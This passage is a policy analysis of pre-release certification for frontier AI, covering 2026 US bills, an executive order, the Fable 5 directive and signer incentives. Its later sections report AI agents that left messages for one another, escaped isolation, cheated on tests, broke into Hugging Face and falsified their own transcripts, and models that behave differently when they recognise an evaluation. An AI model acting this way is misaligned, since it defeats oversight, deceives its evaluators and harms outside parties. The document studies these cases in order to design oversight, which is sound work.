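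A technical standard from 2024 sets unusually precise requirements. Companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 of them for a test, in which at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer. A regulator can easily check these figures by asking the questions again. But many of the questions concern politically forbidden content, discrimination and the rights of other people, so a service could pass and still be able to help a novice grow a pathogen. The measures also do not cover internal deployment, because they exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

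### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It told federal agencies to create a voluntary process in which a developer gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run power grids. Agencies would use classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models the process covered. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

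An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The Center, a law and policy institute, also notes that the order leaves open what happens if the tests take longer than 30 days, or if the government and the developer disagree about a fix. Because the process is voluntary, the developer can apparently release the model in either case.

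Early access could still help testers find a weakness in time for the developer to fix it, or warn a hospital system about a flaw the model can exploit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the benefit depends on whether the major developers take part, how narrowly the government defines a covered model, and whether the review lasts long enough to find the risks. The order did not define a covered model or provide new funding for the work.

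### How the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to restrict two models that Anthropic had already released. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Fable 5 was the publicly available version of Mythos 5, which could find security flaws in software. Anthropic said the directive was so complex to enforce that it had to shut down both models for everyone.

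*Check Before Launch*, a memo by Sexton (2026) for the think tank Third Way, recounts that another company had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and had alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier safety tests. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that the model was safe. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the government justified the restriction with verbal evidence but no expert evaluation report. Commerce lifted the restriction some weeks later after private talks, and Fable 5 returned with tighter safeguards. The administration did not explain what had made the model acceptable.

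The directive may have been sensible, since waiting for a full evaluation could have been dangerous if foreign attackers could use a jailbreak to get at Mythos 5's abilities. But officials never said what Anthropic had to show or how certain they needed to be, so the company could not know what test result it needed to get its models back. Nor could anyone outside the talks judge whether the new safeguards solved the problem.

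The lack of criteria also made it hard to rule out a political motive. In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge ruled that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of power. The administration's allies denied that the dispute influenced the June directive. Sexton notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, did not receive the same treatment, though nobody had reported a comparable jailbreak of it to the administration.

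Sexton concludes that Congress should require a review of every frontier model before release. The Cato Institute opposes a review like the one for new drugs, because it expects the agency to fall under the influence of large companies or to punish firms that politicians dislike. But it calls the existing arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse in some ways than formal licensing, because a drug company that the FDA turns down at least receives technical reasons and can contest them. Both want Congress to specify when the government may intervene, but they disagree about how often it should.

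The episode may also have made the June order less voluntary. A developer that declined to share a model could reasonably fear an export directive, regardless of the order's terms on preclearance. That fear could lead companies to take part in testing, but it gives them a reason to please officials as well as to make their models safer.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

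The Accord resembles the rules on company accounts, with internal controls, auditors and a board committee, but it has no penalty, no officer has to sign a certificate, and companies can release models without waiting for the auditor. Trump described the approach as "self-policing". The text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. Until then, companies can experiment with audits before the details become law, but they can also stop the audits when one becomes inconvenient.

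The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which could expose them to antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. If Congress wants competitors to agree on a common safety standard, it may have to protect that cooperation explicitly.

### Bills that make a release wait

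Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The proposals differ most in what they would require before a release.

| Proposal | Form in December 2026 | What must happen before release | What could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill from 2025 | The developer takes part in government testing | Failure to take part |
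| American AI Security Act | House bill | The National Security Agency reviews the model, and the developer carries out its recommendations | An unmet recommendation, if the agency finishes on time |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | The developer publishes a report on the model | An emergency order from the Commerce secretary |
| Anthropic's proposal | Private draft | The developer tests the model and publishes a report | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
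| National AI Charter Act | Framework without bill text | A federal authority approves each high-risk system | Refusal of approval, or an inspector's shutdown order |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing in 2025. Their bill would create a programme in the Department of Energy, make release conditional on compliance with the programme and impose steep daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over their models and take part in the tests, but the bill does not make release depend on good results. The department would use what it learned to draft a permanent system for Congress.

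The American AI Security Act would give the testers more power. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to each covered model before its first release and after any substantial modification. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to do this, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

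"Has carried out the recommendations" is a better condition for sign-off than "is safe", because an inspector can check whether a developer added a filter or removed a feature. The agency still needs to make the right recommendations. Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the security clearances and capacity to replace a government review. He also said that the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation" (New Jersey 101.5, *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*).

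Under the bill's deemed-approval provision, the developer may release the model if the government's review is late. Suppose five companies each submit six models or major updates a year, an invented but plausible number. The NSA would then have two or three reviews under way at any time if each took 30 days, and about five if each took 60. A dedicated team could probably manage this, but it might not if the definition of "substantial modification" were broad or if several companies submitted models in the same week. An overworked reviewer would also have a reason to send a short list of easy recommendations, since a late list might have no effect.

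Sexton sees the opposite danger in direct government review. Developers release frontier models every few months, but he notes that agencies such as the FDA can take years to decide. He also worries that the White House could use power over releases for reasons unrelated to safety, as critics suspect it did with Fable 5. The NSA's deadline limits delay but does not protect a company from a politically motivated recommendation.

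Senate negotiators considered a broader rule in September. Their draft would have imposed a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises reporting that the government could have blocked certain releases and that companies could have challenged the decision in federal court. The Commerce secretary might also have been able to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A developer would then prepare this evidence only if asked, and could otherwise release its model without it. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests, and the talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

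### The FRONTIER Act and its private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act has attracted more support than most competing bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and by November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It developed out of their longer draft, the Great American AI Act.

The *FRONTIER Act* bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) bases a developer's duties on its size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether to deploy a model and whether to use it internally. It must also hire an independent auditor each year to check that it follows the framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending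 over the same period, must also submit to an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses.

These organisations would assess whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill says this means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A verifier would therefore have to test for dangerous abilities and also weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of a biological attack. The definition also allows a very useful model to carry more risk than a less useful one.

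The bill requires the Commerce Department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified fail to reach the acceptable level, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This should discourage careless approval. It may also lead a verifier to list every weakness it can imagine, because a warning in the report could later save its licence. The serious warnings would then be harder to find.

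Developers would pay the verifiers, so Sexton fears that the verifiers could become rubber stamps, as many of Gujarat's pollution auditors did. The bill requires the Commerce Department to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. The verifiers' independence depends largely on whether those rules go beyond disclosure and change how developers choose and pay them.

Sexton mainly objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it. A model can be released unless the government intervenes. If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then issue an emergency order that suspends or restricts the model's development, deployment or internal use.

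The emergency power may apply to more than emergencies. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of incident. On a literal reading, a model could present such a risk today even if the disaster was years away. A secretary who wanted to stop a model could rely on this wording, but a developer would argue in court that "imminent" must mean more than "present".

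The law could also weaken over time because the Commerce Department can raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but cannot lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could extend the law to cover those models.

Much of the opposition concerns state law. The draft that the bill came from would, for three years, override state laws on the development of AI models. Trahan's office said the legislation would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two software and technology trade associations supported the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, criticised the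 override.

Companies fairly complain that several sets of similar rules add paperwork with little gain in safety. But the Institute for Security and Technology warns that, under OpenAI's proposal, Congress could override state laws years before the federal government has the tests and assessors to replace them. Delaying the override until the Commerce Department has licensed enough verifiers would avoid that gap.

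Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act since the election and may proceed without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

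### A court order or a charter

Anthropic's draft bill would also rely on outside evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and report imminent dangers within 72 hours, but it would make intervention much harder. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

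This would have protected Anthropic from a directive like the one in June, at least until a judge had heard the evidence. A court would require the government to state its reasons, and would be harder for the White House to influence than an agency. But the government would have to prove a danger that the developer understands better, possibly after the developer has published the weights. A judge can issue an emergency order within hours, but someone first has to know there is a reason to ask for one. The draft could reduce this problem by requiring developers to give notice a few weeks before publishing weights.

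Anthropic's public position earlier in the year sounded stricter. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the company's June framework as a testing system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed. The Fable 5 directive came after the framework and before the draft bill, and it may have made the company more wary of giving officials discretion. However, law firms regard the draft as an early version, and Anthropic may have narrowed it simply to win votes.

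The National AI Charter Act, proposed by Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, would require AI companies to hold a public charter to operate, as national banks do, and to renew it every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Companies would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in government testing facilities and get federal approval before releasing them. Each company would also have an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board.

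The quarterly certificates revive the clause that California dropped, but their purpose is different because a separate approval would control the release. The certificates would give executives a personal reason to keep checking the model afterwards. They would work better if they covered specific facts, such as the incidents found that quarter, instead of safety in general.

Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, supports the framework because banks, drug makers and nuclear operators have long had to meet public conditions. The framework also restricts what AI companies may own and requires union and public representatives on their boards, but it does not define an "AI company". Opponents of the ownership rules would have a reason to vote against the safety certificates too, so Jayapal might have a better chance of passing the certificates separately.

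Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for frontier AI. It could settle how to test for a dangerous ability, which would make it clearer what certifiers under any of these bills have to establish. It would constrain a release only if a law or a binding agreement made the developer wait for the test results.

### Prospects in the next Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. According to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), lawmakers are considering federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and a duty to keep a working "kill switch", but have not agreed on which to pass. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would apply regardless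 of test results.

The parties have some room to agree. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee in 2026, said he hoped for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Sponsors may need Republican votes, because Trump has resisted measures that could slow the industry and can veto a bill. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so sponsors would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

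## How AI sign-offs would work under different incentives

The bills waiting for the next Congress would give the sign-off to company executives, private verifiers or a government agency. These signers could see the same test results and decide differently, because they gain and lose different things by signing. The risk-threshold formula, *b* / (*H* + *qL*), gives the highest chance of a false certificate that each would accept. As before, *b* is the gain from acting, *H* the loss from a disaster, *q* the chance that someone discovers the falsehood, and *L* the penalty.

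### Six signers

The table is analysis, not measurement. The numbers are invented, and each row uses that signer's own scale, so only the thresholds are comparable.

| Signer | *b* | *H* | *q* | *L* | Risk threshold | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive with a close rival | 200 | 300 | 0.5 | 500 | 36% | Morton Thiokol's managers before Challenger |
| Chief executive with no close rival | 100 | 300 | 0.5 | 500 | 18% | President Bush and Pakistan in 1990 |
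| Safety officer who cannot be dismissed for refusing | 20 | 200 | 0.5 | 200 | 7% | Allan McDonald at Thiokol |
| Auditor chosen and paid by the developer | 30 | 20 | 0.1 | 200 | 75% | Gujarat's auditors under the old system |
| Auditor assigned from a pool | 5 | 20 | 0.5 | 200 | 4% | Gujarat's auditors under the new system |
| Government that wants a national lead | 300 | 500 | 0.1 | 100 | 59% | The Atomic Energy Commission and Fermi 1 |

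A close rival raises *b*, because customers may go elsewhere if the release is late. Thiokol's managers felt similar pressure because they did not want to lose NASA as a customer. Investigators traced the loss of Challenger to the O-rings within months, but if a terrorist used a model's advice to grow a pathogen, investigators might never learn which model had helped. An AI executive's *q* could therefore be well below 0.5, which would put her threshold above 36 per cent.

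A chief executive without a close rival loses less by waiting. Bush likewise refused to certify Pakistan once the Soviet army had left Afghanistan and he needed Pakistan less. But the United States could manage without Pakistan for about a decade, while an AI company's lead may last only months, and its chief executive may release early to keep it.

The safety officer's *b* is small because she gets no launch bonus and keeps her job if she refuses to sign. If she could lose a job worth 80 to her by refusing, *b* would rise to 100 and her threshold to 33 per cent. McDonald had no job protection when he refused to sign, and Thiokol sent someone else's signature instead. The officer's caution matters only if the law accepts no signature but hers. Even then, the company would choose whom to appoint and could look for someone relaxed about risk.

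When the developer chooses the auditor, *b* includes future contracts. *H* is low because a disaster would mostly hurt other people, and *q* is low because nobody repeats the auditor's tests. Losing a client would hurt a frontier AI auditor more than it would have hurt an auditor in Gujarat, because there are only a few frontier developers and Gujarat's auditors had many plants to work for.

An auditor may also have reason to please a developer that pays it nothing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR took no fee, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation could cover and could remove non-public information from the report. METR stood by its conclusions, but disclosed that worry about discouraging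 developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. An auditor with a legal right of access would not have had this worry, because it would not need an invitation.

Assigning auditors from a pool removes future contracts from *b*, and repeat checks raise *q*, though AI tests are less standardised than Gujarat's pollution readings. An auditor who gains almost nothing by approving a model and risks a penalty only for approving wrongly may refuse nearly every model, so a company needs a way to appeal.

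A government that wants to lead in AI counts military and economic advantage in *b*. Its *q* is low because it can classify the evidence and courts seldom re-examine its findings. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly wanted an American nuclear industry when it permitted construction of the Fermi reactor despite its advisers' doubts. The Commission could still refuse an operating licence after construction, but a government has no later chance to refuse once it approves the publication of a model's weights. Officials may also give *H* more weight than it has in the table, since a disaster would hit their own citizens.

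### Certifying a forecast

U.S. presidents certified that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, which was a statement about the present. A certificate that a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon is partly a forecast, because it covers what people will manage to do with the model over months or years, with tools that may not exist when it is signed.

Drug approval also depends on a forecast, but drug regulators know much better what to look for. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) compares the two fields. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, so researchers have established ways to measure liver damage and estimate its probability from large trials. For frontier AI, experts can list some possible disasters but cannot assign them probabilities, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators stress-tested financial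 institutions before the 2008 crisis, but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

An AI model also changes more than a drug does. Researchers can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Reports about a model are harder to combine if its users have each retrained it or connected it to different software.

An executive whose forecast proves wrong can defend it as an honest judgement. Putting an expiry date on the certificate would shorten the period the forecast has to cover. The certificate could also list changes that would end it early, such as a new tool or a newly discovered way around the safeguards.

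### When models recognise the test

Developers produce most of the evidence about their own models. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that companies still did much of the testing internally. Drug companies also run their own trials, but a model, unlike a patient's liver, may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

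Developers' own documents show that this is common. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic also wrote in the Mythos 5 card that such awareness is "not always verbalized", so it cannot find all of it by reading the model's written reasoning. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

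Anthropic has also looked inside its models for awareness of being tested. According to cheema's (2026) summary in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic judged that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model also did the scoring, and *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a critique of an earlier card, warns that if evaluators come from the same model family as the model they evaluate, their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions.

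The evidence on direction is mixed. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. This suggests that the ordinary tests made the model look slightly too safe. A small experiment in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) found a larger effect. Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when a sentence in the instructions said that the task measured behaviour. The same sentence barely changed the behaviour of the previous version, Fable 5.1. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

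OpenAI found the opposite in a November study by its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They tested whether six models heeded warnings and compared the results with similar situations in records of OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases and 5 to 23 per cent of real ones.

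The reason may be that the models misjudged the test's purpose. They succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they worked out that they should heed the warning, but only 23 per cent when they thought they were being tested on resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the real and test cases matched only roughly.

These results mean that a certifier cannot correct for test awareness by adding a safety margin to a good score, because she does not know how large the error is, and on some tests it may make a system look less safe than it is.

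In an invented example, a certifier thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and her test catches nine out of ten dangerous models and never fails a safe one. A clean result should lower her estimate to about 2 per cent. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and hide what they can do, the test catches only 45 per cent of them, and a clean result should lower her estimate only to about 12 per cent. The safety officer in the table would sign at 2 per cent but not at 12.

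Agents can also falsify the records that a certifier relies on. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents found a way to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. METR found successful falsifications, all small, in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. A certifier therefore needs records kept on a separate system, where the model cannot alter them.

### An attack before any release

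The events that led to the Hugging Face attack began during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs were supposed to work separately and often without internet access. Some could not complete their tasks without a missing file. They began leaving notes for each other in Artifactory, a store of software packages that the company ran for them, and by 26 May they had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

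OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes two more occasions on which staff could have stopped the tests. On 27 June, responders traced a monitoring alert to ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit flaws in software, and saw that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked Artifactory out of service. OpenAI took it offline, repaired the flaws it had found, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

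The agents built a new message board the next day. They searched for ways to cheat on the test, and from 10 July they used exposed passwords and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

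A rule requiring certification only for release would not have covered the research model. A rule requiring it for internal deployment might not have covered the model either, because a lawyer could argue that a company testing a model has not yet deployed it. The rule would have to cover testing explicitly, but it could not require proof that the model was safe, because the company was running the tests partly to find out what the model could do.

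A certificate for training and testing should cover the model's surroundings. An executive could certify that the agents cannot reach the internet, that a monitor reads their reasoning, and that a named person can stop the run. The certificate would lapse if any of these statements proved false. Under this rule, the internet access on 26 May would have stopped the affected runs until someone signed again.

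This might still have failed, because OpenAI had tested its isolation measures and an honest executive could have certified them on 7 July without knowing about the remaining flaws. The statement about monitoring would probably have helped more, because OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitor on these tests and anyone could have checked that. The company says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but that estimate is somewhat generous because OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this attack.

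Carpenter and Ezell also ask whether approval should cover large training runs. They note that an abandoned drug is usually harmless, whereas someone may steal an unreleased model. But if every experiment needed a signature, executives would soon sign without reading. The law could require a certificate before training only for models near the frontier that use tools. The demanding review of a model's capabilities could come later, before release, especially if the company will publish the weights.

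### The argument for mandatory sign-off

The case for making certification compulsory can be set out in four premises:

1. AI companies know more about their models' dangers than outsiders do.
2. Competition rewards them for releasing models anyway.
3. A penalty for false certificates, or a certifier's veto, can offset that reward.
4. Someone can test whether the predicate fact is true.

If all four hold, compulsory certification should prevent some dangerous releases that companies would otherwise make.

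Companies do not always know more about their AI systems than outsiders do. Outsiders found the way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage did not know what another team had seen in May. But the argument requires only that companies can find out more easily than anyone else. They have the weights, the logs and the staff, and an executive who must sign has a reason to ask what other teams have seen. Carpenter and Ezell add that a regulator with a veto usually wants more evidence than a company would gather for itself. A company that expects to submit many products also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

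Competition rewards developers for releasing models, but critics can reply that the reward partly reflects how useful the models are. A delay may keep a model from finding a software flaw before criminals do, or from speeding up medical research. Suppose a model brings the public a benefit of 100 over six months before a better one replaces it. A 30-day delay loses about 17 of that. If a disaster caused by the model would do 10,000 of damage, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least 0.17 percentage points. A review that finds real problems could easily achieve this, but one that only waits for a form to arrive would not. The critics' objection is therefore a good reason to exempt models with no plausible route to severe harm.

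A penalty or veto can offset the reward, but capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, could prevent this. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best where a few large firms dominate, because a regulator can keep track of them. But those firms could also hire the regulator's best staff and supply most of its information. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing comparable exists for frontier AI. Random assignment, published reasons and a levy that companies cannot withdraw would reduce the risk of capture, but they would not stop a president who wanted a particular model approved.

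Developers may also move to a country with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell think this matters more for AI than for drugs, because AI's harms can cross borders. A country can require a certificate for any model sold to its residents, wherever the company trained it. European drug regulation was once less strict than American regulation and later became stricter, so countries do not always compete to weaken their rules. But a sales rule would not prevent someone abroad from publishing weights for anyone to download. For open models, the argument for certification depends on agreements with the few countries that can train them.

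American law also imposes limits. *Governing AI R&D* argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights, though the Supreme Court has not decided either question. If judges treated a release as protected speech, they could still allow licensing with clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. That last requirement is hard to reconcile with a rule that bars release until the company proves a fact. Congress could require the company to submit its evidence and the agency to give reasons if it refuses.

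Congress would also have to grant the power clearly, because the Supreme Court no longer lets agencies find authority over major economic questions in vague old statutes. *Governing AI R&D* warns that even with a new statute, an agency may be too slow. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule 90 more. These steps can add up to seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule, and developers may have released another generation of models by the end. Congress can waive some of these steps, and should at least for updates to the list of required tests.

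The weakest premise is that the predicate can be tested. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk perhaps the most important obstacle to approving AI as the FDA approves drugs. Outside tests can at least distinguish between models. In 25 scenarios run by the testing company Gray Swan, cheating rates ranged from 0.8 per cent of attempts for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. But a low rate could mean either that a model is honest or that it recognised the scenario as a test.

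Drug regulators faced a similar shortage of good measures. In 1906 Congress let federal officials remove bad drugs from the market. It required review before sale in the 1930s, and in 1962 it demanded proof that drugs worked. Officials learned to use stand-ins such as tumour growth, which doctors can measure long before they know whether a cancer drug prolongs life. Carpenter and Ezell hope that lighter AI rules will produce similar knowledge, but they concede that a severe enough accident could come first.

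The reply to this objection is to certify less. An inspector can already check whether a company ran a given test, monitored its agents and kept the results. The four premises support mandatory certification of facts like these now, but they would support mandatory certification of a model's general safety only once much better tests exist.

### One release under two designs

Suppose a company has finished a model and expects its rival to release a similar one in six weeks. The model's results on the standard biology tests were clean, but it may have recognised the tests, so the chief executive still puts the chance that it could help a novice make a biological weapon at 12 per cent. The head of testing proposes a more realistic test that would take three weeks. It has a 20 per cent chance of producing a worrying result, which would raise the estimate to 40 per cent, while a clean result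 would lower it to 5 per cent.

**Self-certification under penalty of perjury.** The chief executive faces the close rival from the table, so *b* is 200 and *H* is 300. She believes that the model is probably safe, so she can sign today without telling the deliberate lie that perjury requires, and the release is worth 164 to her on average. This example assumes that a court would convict her if she saw a worrying result, signed anyway and proved wrong. She would therefore not sign after a worrying result, which makes testing first worth only 148, even before she counts the three lost weeks. She declines the test and releases the model. The head of testing keeps her proposal on file, but it shows only that the chief executive could have known more.

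The law could instead punish her for a false certificate if she had skipped a required test. With the penalty of 500 and an even chance of discovery, signing untested would be worth 134, so she would prefer to test if the time cost her nothing. If the three weeks of testing cost her 40, testing would be worth only 108 and she would again skip it. The penalty would have to exceed about 930 for her to test.

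**Independent review with deemed approval after 30 days.** The company sends the model to an agency, and the release goes ahead unless the agency refuses within 30 days. If a reviewer starts the realistic test at once, she has the result on day 21. She approves after a clean result and refuses after a worrying one. Out of 100 such models, she would stop eight of the twelve dangerous ones, along with twelve harmless ones. The other four dangerous models would be released, compared with all twelve under self-certification.

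Now suppose that two other companies submitted models the same week, so she cannot start until day 12. The test would finish on day 33. On day 29 she can refuse without the result and face an appeal, or do nothing and let the company release the model the next day. The company may offer to finish the test after the release. Drug companies have made many such promises, and Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008 which found that companies had kept 26 of 85 promises within five years. If she accepts, the chance that the released model is dangerous is still 12 per cent, but customers may believe that the government has checked it.

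If the law barred release until the reviewer decided, the company would wait three more days and she would have her result. With a longer queue, the company might wait three months, and its rival, whose model went to a faster reviewer, might already be selling that model. A company in that position should be able to ask a court to set a date for the decision, but release should stay barred until then.
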